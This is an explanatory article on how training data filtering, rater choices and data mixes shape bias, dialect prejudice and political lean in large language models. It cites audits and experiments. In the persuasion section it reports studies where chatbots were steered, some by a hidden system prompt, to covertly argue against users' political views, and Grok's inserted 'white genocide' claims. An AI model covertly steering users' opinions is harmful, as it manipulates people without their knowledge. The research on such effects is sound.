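# Training data diversity, bias and political neutrality in large language models

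## What is asked of a language model when it must be diverse, unbiased and neutral?

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to produce new text, usually in reply to a person's question. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models. The companies that build them are asked to use training data that covers many kinds of people and opinions, to make the models' answers accurate and unbiased, and to keep the models from favouring a side on contested political questions. Some of these demands now apply to federal purchasing in the United States, where Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 directs agencies to buy only language models that meet its tests of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

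People often treat diversity, lack of bias and neutrality as one demand. Whether a company can meet all three together depends partly on what the words mean and partly on how a model is built, because at each stage somebody chooses whose text and whose judgement to use.

### How a model is made

Most developers publish little about their data. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, publishes nearly everything about its Olmo models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in enough detail to follow it from start to finish.

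They began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their software dropped spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages in which a language detector found no English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and deleting copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. The English rule alone is a large decision about whose writing to include. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual training set, reports that about 40% of Common Crawl documents pass its English filter, so an English-only corpus leaves out about 60%.

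The Olmo team trained a small classifier to score pages for quality. As examples of good text, the team chose three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, plus ELI5, a set of answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The bad examples were a sample of ordinary web text. A page therefore scores well if it resembles a helpful explanation, while a sermon, a union leaflet or a post in heavy dialect probably scores worse. This matters even if nobody intends anything political, because the scores determine how often the model encounters a page. In the team's illustration, the bottom 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times each.

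The team also sorted the pages into 24 topics, including politics. To decide how much of each to use, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them on mathematics, code and question answering, and picked the mixture with the best predicted results. That mixture was weighted heavily towards science and software.

In Olmo 3's final data, web pages supply 76.1% of the text, academic PDFs 13.6%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%. These figures are hard to reconcile with a common explanation of political slant, that Reddit and Wikipedia supply the largest share of training data. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, an analysis from the think tank Brookings, includes this explanation. Other companies may use different mixes, and the web crawl may well include some Reddit pages. But in Olmo 3, Reddit's visible influence comes through the filter, where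 a small collection of Reddit text helps set the standard for the rest of the data.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The training software runs the model on about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each one it adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its prediction of the next token slightly. The resulting model can continue almost any text in the style of its sources, but it is not yet an assistant and may respond to a question with a list of further questions.

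In post-training, developers first train the model to imitate example answers. Raters then compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and further training makes answers of that kind more likely. Many companies pay people to do this rating and then train a reward model, which learns to predict the raters' choices and can score new answers in bulk. The people who write the rating guidelines and those who do the rating therefore have a say in which claims get a caveat and what counts as a fair summary of the abortion debate.

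Sometimes no person rates the answers. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step, Ettinger and colleagues took the "better" answer in each pair from Qwen3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the "worse" one from a much smaller Qwen model. Qwen3 32B also scored the open-ended chat answers in the last stage of training. Any leanings Qwen has could pass into Olmo this way.

Finally, the company that runs the chatbot writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user usually never sees. It is the easiest part to change. The politics of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, shifted abruptly twice in 2025. In May, it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on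 political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) uses this episode to illustrate how a company could steer its users through the system prompt or through training. In July, according to Brookings, Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it by morning. The next day's version named low birth rates instead. Brookings thinks post-training is the most likely cause of the change in Grok's politics.

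### Two kinds of diversity and three meanings of bias

If a town newspaper prints letters about a school closure from old and young, rich and poor, newcomers and old families, and every writer opposes the closure, the letters page has demographic diversity but no viewpoint diversity. If the writers are all retired lawyers who split evenly on the question, the page has diverse viewpoints but lacks demographic diversity. Training data can lack either kind. Age, religion, class and region correlate with political opinion to some extent, so widening one kind of diversity will usually widen the other a little, though how much has to be measured.

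"Bias" is the harder word because it has three meanings and people switch between them in public debate. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* that, to a statistician, bias is the difference between an estimate and the truth. A model that regularly underestimates the unemployment rate is biased in this sense, whether or not the error involves a group or party.

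Bias can also mean unequal treatment of groups. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes this as variation in a model's output that depends solely on the social group in the prompt. For example, a chatbot shows demographic bias if it gives worse help to a user who writes in African American English than to one who asks the same thing in standard English. Aldahoul and colleagues survey research in which models attach negative traits to speakers of that dialect, link Muslims with violence, and assign men and women to stereotyped jobs.

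The remaining meaning is political favouritism, or slant. For example, a model might write a rousing speech against a tax cut but a weak, heavily qualified one in favour of it. Slant can also show in how a model treats its users. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports that models from several families were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones in such debates, though changing the political material used to adapt a model could substantially alter that order. Aldahoul and colleagues prefer not to call this bias. They argue that the word implies a deviation from neutrality, which nobody has defined well enough to make such a deviation measurable.

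A model can be unbiased in one sense and biased in another. Most nurses in the United States are women, so a model that writes "she" for every nurse makes few statistical errors but still treats male nurses unequally. Correcting one kind of bias can also introduce another. In 2024 Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images of Nazis, America's Founding Fathers and nineteenth-century senators. Brookings suggests that Google may have overcorrected for racial bias in training. If so, an attempt to fix unequal treatment caused factual errors. Conservatives saw the result as political favouritism. People could therefore call the same images biased, or a correction for bias, and mean different things.

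### Why people make these demands

The case for diverse data is that a model has little else to learn from. If the corpus contains almost nothing about a disease, a trade or a country's courts, the model will be of little use to people who ask about them.

Accuracy and equal treatment matter because people act on a model's answers, and a wrong answer about an immigration form harms the person who receives it whatever their politics. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) classified 4.3 million public chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them, using a broad definition that includes courts, taxes and benefits. Users wanted information, drafts and help with documents far more often than they stated an opinion.

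Neutrality needs more justification. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone can fully achieve it, but they give good reasons to want it: it leaves people free to make up their own minds, it respects those who disagree, and on many questions it is hard to know which view is best. Neutrality also matters for trust, because even correct answers are less useful when people think the model is partisan. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had people discuss a misconception they held with a chatbot that tried to correct it. On a scale from 0 to 4, belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who had heard nothing about the model, but by only 0.86 points among those who had first read the stronger of two warnings that it was politically biased.

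American conservatives complain that the mainstream chatbots lean left, while liberals complain that technology executives are courting the Trump administration. Brookings finds merit in both complaints.

### Can a slanted model change anyone's mind?

People who demand neutrality fear that a model's political slant will spread to the public. Chatbots that openly campaign can shift opinions. In a study that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, more than 2,300 Americans each spent about six minutes with a chatbot that promoted Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that opponents of the promoted candidate warmed to that candidate by up to about four points out of 100, and that the effect had weakened but not vanished a month later. Few people changed how they planned to vote. The participants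 also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which is not how most people encounter chatbots.

Two other experiments address the worry about slant more directly. Aldahoul and colleagues asked 1,523 Americans to consider proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before giving an opinion, most had a three-minute conversation with a model whose leaning on that topic the researchers had already measured. The researchers instructed some models to argue for one side and others only to stay on the topic. Instructions to argue for a side increased a model's influence towards that side by 10.6 percentage points. Without instructions to take a side, the researchers detected no effect and could rule out any as large as the minimum they had defined in advance as meaningful.

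Velez and colleagues tested a more gradual form of persuasion. They built their own chatbot, gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned them to groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had a hidden system prompt instructing it to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

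The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (one standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, those effects come to roughly 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Part of the explanation is that basic income seldom came up. It appeared in only about 3.4% of the first group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to bring economic topics forward. But those who did receive the arguments also moved little, by an estimated 0.068. A passing remark in a chat about something else seems to have little effect. Secrecy does not seem to be the obstacle. In the 2024 experiment by Fisher and colleagues, 299 Democrats and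 Republicans discussed a city budget at length with a model they did not know had been steered, and they shifted money in the direction it had been steered, often against their own party's usual priorities.

The evidence supports the concern that a company can change people's political views by deliberately steering its model, once they are talking politics with it. It gives little support to the broader idea that a mild, unintended lean changes users' views without their noticing. Velez and colleagues caution that they tested a single issue on which few people hold firm views, that they changed only the system prompt and not the training, and that even a tiny effect could matter in a close election.

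Influencing people's opinions is not always a fault in a model. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that conversations of about ten minutes shifted individual opinions by roughly one point on a 0–10 scale, and that the shifts tended to match those in deliberative polls, where citizens meet to discuss an issue at length. A rule that models must never change opinions would forbid this kind of influence as well as propaganda.

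### Two expectations

The three demands might support one another. If errors, unequal treatment and slant all come from gaps in what a model learned, more varied data should reduce all three. Brookings applies the same reasoning to post-training when it recommends using raters from a wider range of political, geographic and demographic backgrounds to reduce partisan skew.

The opposite expectation is that meeting one demand makes the others harder to meet. A filter that raises test scores may do so by removing text from people who write differently. A model can avoid favouring any side by declining every political question, but then it doesn't help the people who ask. Fisher, Appel and colleagues warn that the quality of information may differ between political camps. If it does, treating the camps equally could mean including more false information.

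Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that chatbots in the recent persuasion studies sometimes got facts wrong, especially when they supported right-wing positions. The two expectations lead to different explanations of this finding. A hopeful reader will suspect that the models learned from too little good conservative writing and will want more of it in the data, while a sceptic will reply that the models picked up the errors from the conservative writing they already had.

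## Does data from a wider range of people make a model less biased and more accurate?

More varied training data sometimes makes a model less biased and more accurate. It helps most with mistakes caused by missing data. A model trained on almost no Javanese will write bad Javanese, and the obvious remedy is more Javanese text. More varied data helps much less with prejudice, because a model can learn a dialect well and also learn, from the same data, what other people think of its speakers.

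Much of the research concerns African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many, but not all, African Americans speak. Very little text in African American English reaches the training data, partly because filters remove it.

### What the filters remove

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a useful example of filtering because its creators published their method. They started with the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Their software deleted lines with fewer than three words or no closing punctuation. It also dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English, and pages containing any word from a blocklist. The blocklist was originally made to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words, and it includes slurs but also the word "sex".

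Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without the blocklist and examined what the list had removed. Their counts imply that it removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. They grouped a sample of 100,000 removed pages by vocabulary. Largely sexual groups made up only 31% of the sample, and the rest included pages on medicine, science, law and politics. The blocklist was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. Most of these removed pages that the researchers read were sexual or offensive, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not.

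The blocklist also removed pages in some dialects of English at higher rates than others. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on tweets and local census figures. By that estimate, the list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of pages in White-aligned English.

The blocklist explains only a little of why African American English is so rare in C4. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) estimate that the dialect makes up 0.11% of pages in the version without the blocklist and 0.07% in the version with it. Since the dialect is rare even without the blocklist, either few people write it on pages that Common Crawl collects, or the other filters had already removed it.

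Quality filters such as Olmo 3's are harder to inspect than a word list because they judge a page by its resemblance to examples of good text. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI had used for its 2020 model, GPT-3. The examples of good text for that filter were Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit, and a page's score was the estimated probability that it belonged with them.

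To find out whose writing scores well, they ran the filter on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was small. Scores were about one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. All the school and neighbourhood factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter made a much larger difference. An opinion piece entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food.

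The filter removed some of the variety among writers without selecting more reliable news. Gururangan and colleagues used it to score about 17,600 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers had rated as reliable or unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. The filter did have other uses, since much of the web is code, pornography and repeated boilerplate, and Gururangan and colleagues accept that any corpus needs some selection.

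In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters on a much larger scale. They collected 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page, extracted what the owners said about their work and location, and compared how the filters treated them. Classifiers that used Wikipedia as the standard for good text favoured pages about research, film and music. Pages by home inspectors and estate agents did badly under several filters. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower overall.

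Lucy and colleagues expected the filters to favour the polished prose of organisations, but found that the filters favoured individuals. They also found no significant link between a filter's scores and a country's wealth.

Geography mattered more for the language detectors. One common detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, even though every page in the study had already passed another detector's test for English. This is partly because foreign names of people, places and products make English text look less English, and partly because many of these pages contain two languages. For example, a detector can remove an Osaka hotel's page from an English corpus because it describes the rooms in both English and Japanese.

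### What current corpora contain

Later corpora have not solved the problem. Deas and colleagues examined 12 open English corpora and found that African American English was most common in RedPajama-v2, which is relatively lightly filtered, at 0.18% of documents. It was least common in FineWeb-Edu, which includes only highly educational pages, at 0.0009%. The researchers also tested 16 automatic filters on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than white mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so a formal reference source does not always produce a filter that penalises the dialect.

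Even these small shares are probably too high. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 texts that the software had labelled as African American English. They found recognisable features of the dialect in 45% of the texts labelled with the lowest confidence, but in only 23% of those labelled with the highest. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

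The texts that did contain the dialect were often poor examples of it. The annotators thought that 51% of them were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-made, and some of the others came from companies imitating Black speech to sell things. About 12% of the pages that the software had labelled shared long strings of words with hip-hop lyrics, which are part of Black culture but a poor guide to how someone would ask a chatbot a practical question. The annotators also judged that roughly a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, so a developer who counted these pages as coverage of African Americans would be including many stereotyped portrayals.

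Filters can also remove text that mentions a group, whoever wrote it. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters over sentences from Common Crawl and studied the 72,659 that at least one filter flagged. Among these, a list of sexual vocabulary from C4's filters flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. The figures were 61% for women and 47% for men.

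Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters over-flag marginalised groups, which slightly overstates their results. A list of slurs flagged transgender mentions less often than the other mentions, at 3.5% against 5.7%. Every sentence in the comparison had also already triggered some filter, so the percentages don't measure how much of all text about these groups the filters remove.

The gaps between languages are far larger. mC4, the multilingual version of C4, covers 101 languages. Javanese has tens of millions of speakers, but according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), mC4 has 600,000 tokens of it, about as much text as a handful of novels, compared with 2.7 trillion tokens of English.

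Training data also covers regions unevenly. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) sorted the text in FineWeb and its multilingual successor by region and by cultural topic, such as food or customs. It found some text for every combination, but some regions had more than a hundred times as much as others. It also found that no tests of models' knowledge existed for 21% of the combinations, so developers may never find out if their models lack knowledge of those subjects.

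### What happens to the average

A developer who notices such a gap might give more weight to the missing group's text. This makes the model more accurate overall only if it lowers the average error rate across all groups, with each group counted in proportion to its share of the questions.

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about public benefits. Of its users, 95% write in standard English and get a wrong answer 10% of the time. The other 5% write in a dialect and get a wrong answer 30% of the time. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 30% = 11%. The developer then trains the model on more text in the dialect, and the error rate for dialect users falls to 20%. The table shows three possible outcomes for the standard English users.

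| | Standard English users | Dialect users | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 30% | 11.0% |
| Others unaffected | 10% | 20% | 10.5% |
| Others slightly worse off | 10.5% | 20% | 11.0% |
| Others clearly worse off | 12% | 20% | 12.4% |

The large group is 19 times the size of the small one, so a ten-point improvement for dialect users is cancelled out in the average if everyone else loses about half a point. The gap between the groups narrows in all three cases, including the one where the average gets worse, and in that case part of the narrowing comes from the majority's losses. Readers need both figures, because the gap alone can make a change that worsens the average look good, and the average alone can hide a large improvement for the small group.

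How much the majority loses depends on what the new text replaces. In Olmo 3, the model from the first section, the best-scoring pages could appear seven times in the training data. Replacing the seventh copy of a page with new text probably harms the majority very little. The harm will be greater if the new text replaces material the model had not yet learned. The new text may also help the majority, for example if it explains a benefit that people in both groups ask about.

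The shares in the formula also come from the test, which may not resemble the public. If only one question in a thousand is in African American English, the same ten-point improvement lowers the measured error by a hundredth of a point, which no developer will notice. Deas and colleagues think this is part of why the dialect is so scarce in training data. Developers choose data that raises scores on standard tests, and those tests are unlikely to contain the dialect, so developers have little reason to keep it.

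### What a model can learn from bad text

The case for variety extends even to some toxic or low-quality text. Filtering out toxic pages makes a model less likely to write toxic text, but *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that it also makes the model worse at recognising toxicity. In the same experiments, quality filtering made a model produce more toxic text.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether training a model on toxic text might make it easier to detoxify afterwards. They start from the idea that a model represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space with many dimensions. When there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap, so changing one concept also affects others. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i, whose direction vᵢ has length one, as the largest value of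 |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to every other, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another.

The researchers first trained a tiny model on artificial sequences, with 12 features to store in four dimensions. A perfectly even arrangement would still give an entanglement of 0.43, and typical features ended up at about 0.8. A feature that was rare in the data was more entangled than the others, but its entanglement fell towards their level as the researchers added examples of it. The experiment wasn't specific to toxicity, so if larger models behave similarly, anything rare in the data, such as a dialect or a minority religion, may also become entangled with something else.

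For the main experiment, the researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of clean text from C4 the same and added varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse, so that it made up between 0% and 25% of each version's data. Then they tried to detoxify each model. One method, called steering, shifts selected internal values away from toxicity as the model writes.

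Before any treatment, the model with 10% of its training data from 4chan was more toxic, scoring 49.5 out of 100 on a standard toxicity test, against 41.4 for the model trained only on clean data. After weak steering, the 4chan model scored 16.3 and the clean model 36.3, and the two predicted ordinary text almost equally well. Strong steering lowered the scores to 2.6 and 19.8 but clearly reduced general ability, more so in the 4chan model. Training on pairs of better and worse answers, which is closer to what companies do, gave scores of 27.5 for the 4chan model and 38.9 for the clean one. Training on example answers made hardly any difference. Raising the share of toxic text much above 10% or 15% started to undo the gains.

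Li and colleagues tested small models. They varied the share of toxic text, not the share of text from any group of people, so their result does not show that demographic variety reduces bias. It does count against the assumption that removing all toxic text makes the finished model better behaved. It also suggests that developers should judge their data by how the model behaves after post-training, since that is the version people use.

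### Knowing a dialect and respecting its speakers

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method that linguists use on human listeners. They put tweets in African American English and texts in standard American English into prompts about the person who had said them, then measured which adjectives the model was likely to use for that person. The prompts never mentioned race. In half of the design the two texts had the same meaning, so only the dialect could account for a difference.

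Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When asked explicitly about African Americans, GPT-4 favoured words such as "passionate", "intelligent" and "brilliant". When given only text in African American English, it favoured "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The adjectives the models linked to the dialect were more negative than those in any of the surveys of American stereotypes used for comparison, which went back to 1933. The effect was stronger when a text contained more features of the dialect, and a general bias against dialects or non-standard grammar did not explain it. In hypothetical decisions, the models gave speakers of the dialect less prestigious jobs and sentenced them to death more often.

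Newer models have the same problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China on texts in both varieties. Every model rated African American English as less professional in tone and its speakers as less educated. All 19 also rated the speakers as less hireable, though for five the difference could have been chance. The gaps in ratings of intelligence and toxicity were smaller and less consistent.

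In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) took 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same intent and had three models rate each tweet on 12 traits, first alone and then next to its counterpart. The gaps between the paired tweets' ratings were generally larger when the models saw them side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, the proportion of traits with at least a medium-sized gap rose from 67% to 91%. This matters because an employer who uses a model to sort applications has it compare people.

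The two studies had different results when the prompt was explicit. Hofmann and colleagues got flattering answers when they named African Americans, while Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect often widened the gap, especially in side-by-side comparisons. These results may be compatible, because a model can learn in post-training to speak well of a people without learning that remarks about their dialect are also about them.

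Training on more text in African American English should help a model understand people who speak it, for example when they ask about a prescription, but it does not necessarily reduce the model's bias against them. Some American employers look down on the dialect, so a model may be accurate when it predicts that a speaker will have a harder time getting hired, but it is still unfair to use that prediction to rank the applicant.

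Dodge and colleagues show that a model can be prejudiced against a group even when its training data contains plenty of text about that group. They gave 294,000 questions to a model trained on C4. Each question required it to choose between people of two ethnicities, for example by saying which of two women was a bad driver. The model leaned towards Jewish people and against Arabs. In C4 itself, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The figure for "Arab" is based on 1.2 million words, so C4 had plenty of text about Arabs.

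The source of the text made more difference than the amount. The gap was 7.5 points in C4 as a whole, 4.5 points in its *New York Times* articles, and zero in its articles from Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster. Dodge and colleagues note that they found a correlation and did not show that the text caused the model's bias. Still, a developer who wanted to correct the bias by adding pages that mention Arabs would do well to check who wrote them, because more pages with the same tone would reinforce it.

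Before adding data, it helps to ask what a model is missing. If it lacks vocabulary, facts or familiarity with how people phrase things, then the right data to add is text from the people concerned. However, Lucy and colleagues point out that some writers would rather stay out of training data, and Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more text from a community without its consent puts its privacy at risk. A model that can process a dialect also doesn't need to reply in it. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English.

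### Who rates the answers

In post-training, a small number of people can influence the model more directly than millions of web authors do, so the Brookings analysis recommended choosing raters from a wider range of backgrounds.

There is some evidence that it matters whose judgments are used to score text. Gururangan and colleagues cite research on the Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector, which found that its scores match the attitudes of conservative, white, female annotators, who tend to find African American dialects more toxic. Li and colleagues used this detector to score their models. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes similar research on reward models, which were about 4% less accurate on average for text in African American English and often scored the mainstream version higher. A developer who trains on such scores passes the bias on to the finished model.

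Speakers of a dialect can catch mistakes of this kind because they know when a phrase is ordinary and when it is hostile, but they don't all agree on what a model should say. The three native speakers who worked with Deas and colleagues agreed well on whether a text contained the dialect and whether a native speaker had probably written it. They agreed far less on whether the text was appropriate for a language model to produce (0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give) and whether it reinforced a stereotype (−0.02). All three had a background in linguistics, so a broader sample of speakers might well have disagreed even more. Hiring one person from each group and treating their answers as the group's view would therefore be a mistake.

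Two students who annotated sentences for Stranisci and colleagues would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged, for reasons no word list could take into account, such as providing practical medical information or giving visibility to a sex worker. But the students sometimes disagreed about whether to remove a sentence, with an agreement of 0.46, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. The 88.5% figure is good evidence that the filters are crude, but two students' judgements of such a sample are weak evidence of what the public would want to keep.

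Even a well-chosen group of raters can have little effect if the developer averages their ratings. If 5% of the raters come from a minority and the reward model learns to predict the typical choice, it will give higher scores to the answers the other 95% prefer wherever the two groups differ. To benefit from the raters' diversity, the developer has to record who gave each rating and then decide how much weight each group should have, or let the model answer different users differently. Choosing the weights is a value judgement that recruiting more raters does not settle.

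Dialect prejudice is also hard for raters to detect. A rater usually compares two answers to the same question, but the prejudice lies in the difference between answers to two people who asked the same thing in different ways. A rater who sees only one of those conversations can't see that difference, whereas an insulting sentence about African Americans is easy to spot and mark down. This would fit Hofmann and colleagues' report that training with human feedback did not reduce the hidden prejudice and widened the gap between models' statements about African Americans and their judgments of a speaker of the dialect.

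The natural remedy is to train on matched pairs. Kondapally and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. They trained it to give the African American English version of each tweet the same score it had given the standard English version. When the model then rated tweets one at a time, the gap between the two versions shrank for about half of the 12 traits and grew for several others, including intelligence. When it rated them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The training had used scores for single tweets, and what the model learned mostly did not carry over to side-by-side ratings, where the gap had been largest before training.

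## How do the political views in training data shape a model?

In the English-language training corpora that researchers have audited, left-leaning pages outnumber right-leaning ones, and models trained on those corpora usually lean left as well. Experiments partly support the idea that the pages cause this lean, since extra training on partisan text shifts a model's political views. They give much less support to the idea that equal numbers of left and right pages would remove the lean, because post-training has a large influence on which of the many voices in its data a model adopts as an assistant.

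### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning pages

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev et al., 2025) audited the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. A revised version covers Olmo 3 and two other open models, Falcon2 and Pythia, whose training data comes from different collections.

OLMo 2's main pretraining set, Dolma, is 22.4 terabytes, so researchers drew a random sample of about 300,000 documents. They had a language model label each document as left, right or neutral. The neutral label also covered documents with no political content, which make up most of the web. The researchers drew the sample in two parts, and the share of left-leaning documents was 4.1% in the first and 4.3% in the second, so chance in the sampling had little effect.

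| OLMo 2 training set | Stage | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | Main pretraining | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Dolmino | End of pretraining | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| Example answers | Post-training | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| Preference pairs | Post-training | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

The labels contain errors, and because partisan pages are so rare, even a modest error rate could distort these ratios. Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on 4,434 articles from popular American news outlets that human experts had rated. It labelled 14.1% of the neutral articles as left and 5.5% as right. If its errors on Dolma's neutral pages split the same way, they alone would produce about 2.6 false "left" labels for every false "right" one, which is close to the ratio in the table. Most neutral web pages are about subjects like sport or software and should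 be easier to label than news, so the error rate on Dolma is surely lower. Still, the OLMo 2 figures alone are weak evidence of how large the skew is.

The revised audit is more convincing. It combines the labels of two newer models, each with a macro-F1 of about 0.7 on the news articles. (Macro-F1 penalizes missed and false labels, weights the three classes equally, and is 1 for a perfect classifier.) Both models miss left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones. One found 73% of the right-leaning articles but only 51% of the left-leaning ones. Even so, the pretraining sets had 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In Olmo 3's post-training data, the ratio was 6.3 to one for example answers and 4.5 to one for preference pairs.

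Ceron and colleagues also checked the skew by counting pages from news outlets with a known lean. In Olmo 3's main pretraining set, 85% of these pages came from left-leaning outlets. This check is weaker than it looks, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list counted as left-leaning. An outlet counted as left-leaning if the experts had rated more of its articles left than right, even if they had rated most neutral.

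Left- and right-leaning documents also come from somewhat different sources. Among the 25 largest sources in Dolma, blogs account for 17% of right-leaning documents and 12% of left-leaning ones, while leading news outlets account for 7% and 11%, respectively. The main left-leaning outlets in OLMo 2's data are *The Guardian* and *HuffPost*. Established conservative titles such as *National Review* and *The Telegraph* supply less text to Dolma than online communities and sites such as FreeRepublic and Townhall. The contrast is sharper in Dolmino, which has stricter quality filters. There, right-leaning text consists almost entirely of blog posts, plus some text from the Institute for Creation Research and Conservapedia, two fundamentalist Christian sites.

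In this mix, professional journalists therefore make the left's case more often than the right's. That might help explain why the chatbots in persuasion studies made more factual errors when they argued for right-wing positions, although nobody has traced those errors to particular pages. It also means a model could learn very different versions of conservatism from two corpora with the same ratio of left-wing to right-wing text.

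A separate audit of C4, the corpus with the blocklist, suggests that the lean depends on the subject. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) had a language model annotate pages on 15 contested topics while playing a range of personas. The corpus leaned clearly progressive on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but was fairly balanced on economics. The blocklist may have contributed to the progressive lean, since it includes slurs and so probably removes more hostile pages about gay people than sympathetic ones.

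Ceron and colleagues did find a lean on economics in their Dolma sample, where 2,134 documents opposed free-market policies and 681 supported them. The studies used different corpora and labelling methods, so it is hard to tell whether the disagreement is about what the web contains or about what counts as a left-wing view of the economy.

### What a correlation over eight issues can show

Ceron and colleagues recorded whether the partisan documents in training data supported or opposed eight broad policies. In the Dolma sample, 1,513 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 376 opposed it, while 413 supported restricting migration and 588 opposed it. The researchers then measured each model's stance on the same policies and calculated the correlation between the two sets of eight numbers. A correlation of 1 means the numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means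 they have no linear relationship.

The average correlation in the latest version is 0.88. The Olmo 3 base model, which has had no post-training, has a correlation of 0.92 with its main pretraining data, and the version trained on example answers has a correlation of 0.96 with those answers. For Pythia, which often gave unusable answers, the correlation is 0.66 and could be due to chance.

Even the high correlations are imprecise because they are based on only eight issues. Falcon2's correlation of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be anywhere from moderate to nearly perfect.

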